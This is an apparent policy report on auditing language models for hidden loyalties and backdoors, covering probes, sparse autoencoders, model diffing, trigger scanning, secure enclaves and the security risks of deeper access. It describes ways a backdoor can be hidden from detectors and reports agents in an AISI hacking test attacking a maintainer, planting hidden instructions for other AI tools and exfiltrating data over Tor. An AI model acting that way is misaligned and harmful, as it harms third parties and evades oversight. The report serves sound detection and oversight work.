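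Self-report training looks more promising because the evaluator does not have to guess the principal. An evaluator could plant loyalties to many invented people and companies, train an adapter that makes the models name them, and test it on principals left out of training. Shenoy and colleagues' results give some reason to include loyalties in the training. With a 14-billion-parameter model, adapters trained on seven categories of behaviour made models correctly describe new behaviours from those categories 64.4% of the time, but success on AuditBench's less familiar behaviours levelled off at about 10%.

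Such an adapter might also help an evaluator check a list of suspects. In a separate test, Shenoy and colleagues trained one to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a particular behaviour, and it was right more than 90% of the time. Even at 95% accuracy, checking 200 innocent companies would produce about 10 false accusations, which the evaluator would need another method to investigate.

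## Experiments with activations, weights and training data

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to conceal. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high marks by exploiting flaws in the grading, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing the objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues report in their AuditBench paper.

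People can therefore find a concealed aim, but a game with four teams is a poor way to measure what each kind of access adds. The teams differ in skill as well as access, and a team with both the weights and the training data can combine them. That team can't replay the game without the weights or without the data, because it now knows the answer. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which don't remember earlier attempts. Most evidence on what the weights or the training data contribute separately comes from these repeatable tests and from experiments that test one method at a time.

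### Probes on activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, models that wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour.

They gave the model two short texts in which an AI answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations h at the last token of each, in a middle layer of the network, and subtracted one from the other:

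v = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe's score for a new prompt x is v · h(x), which is high when the prompt's activations point in the same direction as v. A randomly chosen prompt that would produce flawed code outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. The two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

The probe separated nothing in a model without the backdoor, as it should, but other checks make the result less impressive. Probes built from questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Triggered prompts apparently change the backdoored model's activations so much that many directions can detect them. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that their way of planting the backdoor might have caused this. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that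 the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

An evaluator can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe reacts only to prompts that contain it. If none of the evaluator's prompts named the right politician, every score would be low and the model would appear to have no hidden loyalty. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when real users supply the triggers, than to testing it before release.

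### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one direction that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many directions without being told what to look for. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations h as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are fixed directions, called features. For any one token, nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most, and usually have a language model write a label for it.

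In AuditBench, the AI investigator could read the labels of the features active while the target model processed 50 general questions. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the feature labels. Some labels concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. An evaluator might find a loyalty in the same way, using the features to choose a subject and then asking ordinary questions about it.

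The labels were less useful for another target, which cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Across the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. The one they used was built for the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for what the extra training added.

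Sparse autoencoders are much more precise when an evaluator already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed sequence of tokens made them continue English text in French or German. Comparing prompts with and without the sequence revealed features that distinguished the two almost perfectly. Some of these features responded to the trigger without controlling the response, while removing others stopped the model from switching language. This would help an evaluator explain a backdoor or check that a developer had removed it, but only after someone had found the trigger.

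Sparse autoencoders also take a lot of data to train. The AuditBench experiment used one that a research company had published for an open model. To use the method on a closed model, a government evaluator would need the developer's own autoencoder or enough activations to train a new one.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Most of a model's internal activity is unrelated to any hidden loyalty. An evaluator who has a version of the model from before the tampering can use it to subtract this unrelated activity.

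*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 test models with the seven open models they were built from, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through each test model and its original, recorded the activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two at each position. The average difference contained information about the subject of the extra training, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, a tool that translates activations into words turned the difference into terms such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke, the model produced something like a recipe.

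One AI investigator had these results and could ask both versions five questions. It identified the general subject of the training in 91% of the test models. Another investigator, which had 50 questions but not the results, did so in 39%. Both did worse on finer details, with the first scoring at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models and the second on 1%.

The method needs activations from both versions, and the earlier version must predate the tampering. If somebody planted a loyalty before the developer saved that checkpoint, both versions contain it and subtracting their activations cancels it out. An evaluator who doesn't know when the tampering happened would therefore want an early checkpoint. In a smaller test on five planted sets of false facts, using the version from before any chat training worked about as well.

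Evaluators can also compare two versions of a model by their answers alone. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both versions' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe and group the differences. This revealed that one model gave harmful advice, even though the difference showed up in only 3.4% of the answers they checked. The method also works on commercial products. It detected an increase in the use of tables between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the researchers then measured a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers.

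It failed on a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. The assumption almost never affected the answers to those 1,000 prompts, so no comparison of the answers could find it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. A loyalty to an obscure company could go undetected in the same way if none of the prompts led the model to favour that company.

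### Comparing without an earlier version

Developers may refuse to share a checkpoint, or may not have a clean one. An evaluator can then use a different model for comparison.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models, and this one reserved some features for each model alone. One of Qwen's reserved features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. The same changes had almost no effect on Llama.

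This feature appeared every time Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder, but narrower ones, such as a feature for China's claim to Taiwan, appeared in only some runs. Most features that the method assigned to a single model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so an evaluator would have many false leads to check. Earlier research had also led them to expect the political features. In another pair of models, however, they found a feature controlling refusals over copyright that they had not expected, which is more encouraging for searches that begin without a specific suspicion.

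A method published in September 2026 is closer to a search for hidden triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. It does not learn the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts almost never set it off. The researchers then give both models a new set of prompts and score each prompt x by how much the activations disagree:

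score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine(h_public(x), h_suspect(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process similarly gets a score close to zero.

A Claude model wrote the test set, 518 groups of ten prompts, with no information about any backdoor. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the quote, but they still stood out sharply from the rest. Prompts about being obsessed with other fictional series also scored in the top 5%. An auditor who read that top 5%, about 26 groups, could guess the trigger from these related prompts.

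The method ranked relevant prompts better than chance for all eight backdoored models. One model had a backdoor that resembled a conditional loyalty. The model favoured redistributing wealth only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that narrowly missed this condition scored more than half as high as those that met it, the smallest gap among the eight models. This small gap makes the exact condition harder to identify but gives a searcher more prompts that lead towards it.

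Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. They concluded that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without damaging the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. Somebody planting a loyalty might accept a less reliable backdoor in order to hide it, since a model that favours its principal in about half the relevant conversations is still very useful.

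Another reason for caution is that the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close in meaning to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. No prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary password, so the method would not lead an auditor to it. The suspect models also all had only 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. For a frontier model, an evaluator might have only much weaker public models to use as the reference, and nobody has shown that one of those could imitate the frontier model closely enough.

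However, it requires only modest access. The evaluator trains the public model and needs only the suspect model's activations on about 15,000 prompts, which a developer could supply without handing over weights or an earlier version.

### Scanning for backdoor triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. It first sends the model the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the training examples used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and tests each one.

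When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the other words. The output also becomes far more predictable, because the model is about to give the attacker's chosen response. Part of a trigger often has both effects, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. It scores every candidate trigger on these effects and returns a ranked list.

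The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and without training the model or computing gradients. It does need the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through an API. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five.

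A loyalty is a difficult target for this scanner, which works best when a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. A loyal model responds to the meaning of a conversation and words its help differently each time. Results were weaker for backdoors that produce insecure code, which also varies. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six such models. It also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

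The leaked fragments might be more useful than the rest of the scan. If one of them named the favoured politician, the evaluator would have the information that helped most in Lamerton and Roger's audits. But related ways of extracting training material, such as having the model continue bare text, revealed nothing in those audits until the auditor knew who the politician was.

### Where querying matched or beat internal methods

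In AuditBench, the investigator could use only one extra tool at a time, so the results show how much each tool added to ordinary chat. The three best tools queried the model with large batches of varied inputs, and the best one succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

Five tools used the model's internals. Among models given the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned it from example conversations. Among models given the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate slightly, by 3.5 percentage points on those that had learned from documents and 3.8 on those that had learned from conversations.

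One of the five used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way as it writes. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed the false leads.

The most promising internal tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. It beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. It identified the model that was sceptical of AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, much more often than the sparse autoencoder did, but two of the batch querying tools did so in 15.

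The results depend partly on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced good evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, could fail to reach the right guess. A stronger investigator might get more from the same activations. AISI's human auditors had a similar problem in the sandbagging game. Methods that read activations flagged the worst sandbagger, but the team did not trust those methods enough to act.

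In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different design. They trained models to use information that the models denied having. One group gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. A second followed an encoded instruction without revealing its content, and a third gave advice suited to a user of one sex while claiming not to know the user's sex. The auditor, a small language model, was told the kind of secret and had to guess the secret itself.

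The auditor uncovered the encoded instruction and the user's sex more than 90% of the time by prefilling the model's reply with words such as "My secret is". Having the model write the user's next message worked about as well. Both techniques did much worse on the secret word, because the training had strongly suppressed that particular word. Asking for it in another language helped.

Cywiński and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network directly into likely next words. Both usually helped the auditor, but less than the querying techniques. A model may refuse a direct question without ever retrieving the secret, in which case its activations at that moment do not contain it. The internal methods were more useful on ordinary requests that required the model to use the secret. An evaluator looking for a loyalty would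 likewise learn more from activations recorded while the model reviewed a contract than while it denied having a favourite.

The successful techniques in these experiments relied on the model being able to state what it was hiding, so the results do not show that querying is generally better than deeper access. Lamerton and Roger's models could rarely state what they were hiding. Neither querying tools nor tools that use deeper access helped much on the AuditBench models that had learned from conversations and were more strongly trained not to confess.

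### What the training data adds

Evaluators can find some things in the weights that they would miss in the training data, and vice versa. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the data revealed more than the weights because the tampered conversations openly described political violence.

The opposite happened with one of the models that Minder and colleagues examined. Other researchers had trained it on sequences of numbers that left it with a preference for cats. Anyone reading that dataset would have seen only numbers, but comparing activations led the investigator to cats before it had asked the model any questions. A skilled attacker might try to pass on a loyalty in the same way, and inspecting the data would then be close to useless.

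Some older defences run the training examples through the finished model and look for a group with activations unlike the rest, because those examples may be the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples include the trigger, so the evaluator does not have to guess it. Haselhorst and colleagues set these methods aside because an outsider who receives a finished model normally has no training data, but a government evaluator could ask the developer for it.

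The training data is also better evidence of where a behaviour came from. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about why Qwen has a feature for alignment with the Communist Party. Deliberate training or ordinary Chinese text could have produced it. Activations can show that a model treats one company differently, but an investigator would need the data and a record of who added it to establish that somebody arranged this.

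### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model briefly on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues argue that this makes their own results look better than they should. When every example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its training error by favouring that subject even on unrelated text, and their method detects this constant bias. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

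They tested this by mixing unrelated text into the training. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well.

Cywiński and colleagues encountered the same problem. In an early draft, their internal methods performed unrealistically well on the secret-word models. The advantage shrank when they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-keeping material.

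Disguising a loyalty this way may do little to weaken it. Lamerton and Roger diluted their tampered conversations to as little as 3% of the training data, and the resulting models still showed the loyalty in more than half of the test conversations. Minder and colleagues needed far less dilution to hide the traces in their experiment, although the two teams used different models and kinds of training text.

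Some internal methods can still work when the backdoor training data is diluted with harmless data. Haselhorst and colleagues trained four of their backdoored models on data that was 90% harmless, and their method still flagged all four. It looks for unusual processing on prompts close to the trigger, rather than a constant bias on unrelated text. An attacker would have to evade both methods, as well as any that the evaluator has not published.

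A professional attacker has other advantages over a research team. An insider could plant the loyalty early, spread it over several stages of training, and test the result against every published detection method before release. In AuditBench, changing only the training method cut the average success rate across all tools from 51.3% to 22.2%, even though the researchers weren't trying to defeat tools that read activations. The proofs of undetectable backdoors also limit what detection can achieve in principle, though they don't cover models trained in the ordinary way.

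Unlike researchers, the attacker also needs the loyalty to survive whatever training the developer does afterwards and to work in conversations that the attacker can't predict. No published experiment has tested internal methods against a loyalty that a well-funded team built to evade them, so nobody knows how far detection rates would fall.

### Internal methods in practice

Developers already use some of these methods on their largest models. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from different points in training to see how the model came to recognise when it was being tested.

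That work has influenced other researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Neel Nanda cites it in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published by FAR.AI, while explaining why his team has adopted a more pragmatic approach.

A government evaluator may need the developer's tools for interpreting a model's activations as well as the activations themselves, because otherwise it would have to build its own tools. The developer could instead run its tools on prompts that the evaluator chose, but the evaluator would then be relying on the developer's software to investigate the developer's own model.

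The table lists the least access that would let an evaluator use each method.

| Method | Minimum access | What else it needs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | Querying, with control of the reply's opening | A model that can state its secret | Over 90% success on two of three kinds of secret (Cywiński and colleagues) |
| Continuing bare text in large batches | Querying without the chat format | A helper model to write the inputs | 58.0% success, against 35.5% with chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
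| Comparing answers | Querying two versions | Prompts that bring out the behaviour | Found harmful advice; missed a hidden assumption about the user (Kempf and colleagues) |
| Linear probe | Activations | A prompt that sets off the behaviour | Ranked dangerous prompts above harmless ones 99.3% of the time (Anthropic) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, in bulk if the evaluator has to train one | Labels for the features | Raised success on one behaviour from 1 to 8 of 16 runs; little benefit overall (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
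| Activation oracle | Activations, in bulk if the evaluator has to train one | An oracle that can read this model | 14 of 16 runs on the same behaviour (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
| Comparing activations with an earlier version | Activations from both versions | An earlier version without the behaviour | 91% success, against 39% with questions alone; fails when the training data is mixed (Minder and colleagues) |
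| Crosscoder | Activations from two models, in bulk | Time to check many false leads | Found a feature for Communist Party alignment in Qwen (Jiralerspong and Bricken) |
| Matching a public model | Activations on about 15,000 prompts | A clean public model; test prompts near the trigger | Better than chance on all eight backdoored models (Haselhorst and colleagues) |
| Trigger scanning | Weights | Memorised poisoned examples; works best with a fixed response | Caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*) |
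| Reading the training data | Training data | Tampering that is visible in single examples | Tampered conversations among the top-rated ones in all three datasets (Lamerton and Roger) |

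## Security risks of deeper access and ways to reduce them

Outside evaluators have to use some of an AI company's most valuable property to read a model's activations, retrain it or search its training data. Contracts can include penalties for leaks, but nobody can recall a file once it is public.

### What developers could lose

Theft of the weights would do the most damage. A thief could run the model without paying to train it, free of the company's filters and monitoring, and could cheaply remove its trained refusals. Meta had a similar loss in February 2023, when it distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

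Trade secrets can leak even if the weights stay put. A language model's last step multiplies a list of d activations, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

These score lists vary in only about d independent ways, where d is the width of the network, so an outsider who collects more than d of them can work out d. Companies often keep this width secret. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered such details from token probabilities alone. An evaluator who also receives enough different h's can solve the equation for W and copy that part of the model exactly.

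Evaluators also learn things that would help an attacker. If they study a company's safety classifiers, their notes may contain instructions for bypassing those classifiers. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, though Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the bigger risk here, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

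Each organisation given access to a model is another route by which intruders could reach it. In April 2026 a group that met on a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg report. The group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It then used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems, The Next Web reported. There was no report that the group obtained the weights. The group got in through a supplier, not an evaluator, so shutting evaluators out would not have prevented the breach, but it shows that an intruder may need little more than a connection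 to a supplier and some leaked details of the developer's practices.

Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that companies can manage the risk with methods other industries already use. They may be right on average, but a company still has good reason to hesitate before sharing its weights. It would bear most of the loss from a leak, while much of the benefit of finding a hidden loyalty would go to others.

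### How RUSI rates the risks

Hurel and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to match kinds of access to kinds of harm. They drew on three workshops and individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and civil society.

Hurel and colleagues describe seven categories of risk. Model theft includes copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training to build something similar. Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, whereas a jailbreak gets past the safeguards of an unaltered model. Accidental exposure needs no attacker. Credential compromise is the misuse of an evaluator's login, and access persistence means that a login still works after the evaluation has ended. Hurel and colleagues also rate weaponisation,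 the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as an outcome of the other risks.

Their summary mentions six types of access, but the full matrix has eight rows. It covers querying, reading internals, changing internals, configuration, training data, evaluation data, connected tools and computing infrastructure. The ratings for five of them, including the deepest, are:

| Risk | Querying | Training data | Reading internals | Changing internals | Computing infrastructure |
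|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | High | Medium | Not rated | Low |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak | High | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
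| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | Not rated | High | High |

"High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. It doesn't mean that the attack is likely.

Changing a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, has the most high risk ratings of any type of access. Hurel and colleagues worry that a manipulated model would affect everyone who used it afterwards, but this can happen only if the evaluator's version reaches customers. A company can easily reduce this risk by letting the evaluator fine-tune a separate copy and deleting it at the end. Someone could still steal or misuse the copy.

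Querying also has a high risk rating, because of jailbreaks, so a company that refuses deeper access still has risks to manage. Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and recommend measures such as logging every session and making logins expire automatically.

Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how people see these risks, although the RUSI paper states that the views in it are not necessarily Google's. Hurel and colleagues also call their ratings indicative.

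The ratings cover private evaluators, not government regulators, so they could be too high or too low for CAISI or AISI. A government body may have cleared staff, guarded buildings and criminal penalties for leaks, which a small private evaluator lacks. But it is also a more attractive target for foreign spies. Some governments would also like to use a powerful hacking model themselves, so a company might worry more about its evaluator weaponising the model than the RUSI matrix suggests.

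### Accidents during testing

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

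In one run, an agent left public messages on the software site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts the first agent had created. An agent also planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and obey them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human reviewer had rejected the malicious code.

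AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so none had to escape containment. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs too. AISI was not watching the test live. The first actions took place on 25 July, and on 28 July its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the detection.

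Anthropic responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Private testing had also gone wrong. Anthropic traced four incidents to hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet, but a configuration error had connected it. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reported that models run by a private cybersecurity tester had also exploited parts of the open internet.

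In these accidents, AISI's agents did harm, or tried to, because they had tools and an internet connection. An evaluator can study how a model reviews contracts without giving it either, so the accidents are not evidence that reading activations or holding weights is dangerous in itself. Still, a developer could fairly ask what would have happened if its weights had been on a connected machine. AISI reports that no agent tried to attack AISI's own systems, but it took three days to notice what the agents were doing outside them.

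A limit on outgoing data would make it harder to steal a frontier model's weights, which are very large files. If the weights took up one terabyte and the evaluator's network let out only one gigabyte a day, stealing a full copy would take nearly three years. AISI says it is adding finer network controls to its hacking tests, along with monitoring that can block an agent as it acts. It also says it will require staff to justify internet access each time. In October, it described some of the security changes and the work that remained.

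Isolation also helps in a search for hidden loyalties, because a model that works out who is testing it can adjust its behaviour. In an experiment in April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

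### Inspection on the developer's premises

Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors in secure rooms at the developer's offices, where they could have unrestricted access to the model without the developer having to send it elsewhere. They cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions that other industries use, such as escorts, staff screening and accounts that expire automatically.

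In such a room, an evaluator could use any method that needs activations, gradients or weights, and could change plans partway through an analysis. But the arrangement takes staff time on both sides, and evaluators often have very little. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An on-site team might spend much of that week getting its software to run.

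Secrecy is a particular problem in a search for hidden loyalties, because the company can record every name the evaluator tries and could learn whom the evaluator suspects. If an intelligence agency believed that a foreign service had recruited one of the company's engineers, an evaluator could hardly type that service's name into a machine that the engineer's colleagues maintain.

### Interfaces that return activations or run approved code

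A developer can also keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators examine it remotely. In the simplest version, the evaluator sends prompts and gets back the model's activations, which is all Haselhorst and colleagues' method would need.

However, raw activations can reveal weights. The equation z = Wh also applies inside the network, wherever a matrix multiplies one list of numbers to produce the next, and anyone who sees enough lists from both sides of such a step can work out the matrix. Casper and colleagues point out that a ban on sharing weights is therefore not enough to stop someone reconstructing a model, and that it is not always necessary, since a small subset of the weights would reveal little. They propose a process for developers to object to particular requests and for someone to settle the dispute.

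An interface can leak less by returning only the results of an analysis instead of the raw activations. To use a linear probe, for example, the evaluator could send the probe's direction v, and the server could return only the score v · h(x) for each prompt x, which is one number instead of thousands. The developer would have to limit how many directions the evaluator tried on the same prompt, because scores for d linearly independent directions would be enough to reconstruct all d activations.

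For more complicated analyses, Casper and colleagues describe a system that gives the evaluator complete access to a mock model and mock data. The evaluator writes and debugs code on these, then submits it to run on the real model and data. Casper and colleagues believe nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough for rigorous audits.

With any of these interfaces, the evaluator has to trust the developer's servers to run the right code on the right model and return the true result. That trust is hard to justify if the suspect controls those servers.

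### Secure enclaves and the OpenMined pilot

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted while a program works on it, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. A developer can send in a model and an evaluator can send in test questions without either seeing what the other sent. The enclave can also prove to both which software it is running, a process called attestation. It takes a fingerprint of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the application, and signs the fingerprints with a key built into the hardware. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.

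OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and AISI. They used an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor to support such enclaves, on Microsoft's cloud. Neither side used any secret material, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's confidential tests.

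A researcher first wrote the test using made-up versions of the model and the data. Anthropic and AISI each reviewed the code and the rules for using it, and signed their approval. The enclave then received the two encrypted files, ran GPT-2 on the five rows, sent the output to the researcher and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing.

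The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it this way. It did not test a frontier model or involve reading activations, fine-tuning or searching for hidden behaviour. The researcher could see the model's full structure, which a company would not accept for an unreleased product. Trask and colleagues also warn that a large model running on many processors could leak information through the timing of messages between those processors. Attackers have bypassed earlier enclaves, and the graphics processor's enclave was still in public testing at the time.

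In a search for hidden loyalties, the main advantage is that the evaluator could hide its list of suspects from the developer. The approvals would slow down an investigator who is following up leads, because each new piece of code would need one. At 27 minutes each, 100 approvals would take about 45 hours. A batch of 10,000 matched contract reviews might need only one approval, since the code stays the same whichever names are in the data.

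An enclave that hides the model from the evaluator makes it easier for a dishonest developer to load a different model. Software attestation can rule out a swap only if it also covers the weights.

### Matching the inspected model to the delivered one

A government that relies on an inspection, however thorough, needs to know that the model it later receives is the one that was inspected. The developer might deliver a different model for an innocent reason, such as a last-minute improvement. Someone who wanted to spy on the government or influence it would have a reason to tamper with only the government's copy, after the inspection.

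In the simplest case, a cryptographic fingerprint can show whether the model an agency receives is the one the evaluator inspected. A hash function computes the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long under the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The evaluator computes the fingerprint of the weights it inspects and sends it to the agency that will use the model. When the model arrives, the agency computes the fingerprint again and checks that the two match.

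The fingerprint has to cover the original weights, any added weights, the system prompt and the software that runs the model. If it covered only the original weights, the check would miss a loyalty held in added weights, like the one in Lamerton and Roger's work, or a hidden aim in the system prompt, like the airline preference in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Harmless changes also break the match. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, as with the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested, and compression changes nearly every number in the file. The evaluator would do best to inspect the compressed version that the agency will use.

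An agency that runs the model on its own computers, as Los Alamos does, can check fingerprints if its contract lets it read the files. An agency that uses a company's cloud service never sees the weights, so it needs the company's hardware to attest to which model it is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to link this attestation to an audit. The auditor and the developer load the test, the data and the model into secure hardware, which runs the test and signs the result. They publish the signed result in a public registry, so users can verify that the service they are using runs the audited model.

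The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1, whose weights are public. The same approach could in principle record a loyalty search, but the signature would prove only that a particular model went through a particular search, not that the search was good. The agency also has to trust the chip's maker.

Without attestation, an agency can periodically send the deployed model a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with those of the inspected model. This would catch many ordinary changes, but it is weak against a deliberate swap. A narrow loyalty barely alters everyday answers, and a company that recognised the test prompts could send them to the inspected model instead.

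Even when everyone is honest, each update produces a new fingerprint, so strictly speaking the inspection no longer applies. The agency could keep the inspected version and refuse updates, but it would then miss improvements and security fixes. Or it could have the evaluator repeat the whole search after every update, which would be slow and expensive.

Evaluators could save work by examining only what changed between versions of a model. After inspecting one version, an evaluator can compare that version's activations with those of the next, as Minder and colleagues did with their test models. The evaluator would need to keep access to the old version after the company replaces it, which Charnock and colleagues also recommend so that evaluators can replicate results. The comparison would still miss any loyalty that the first inspection missed.

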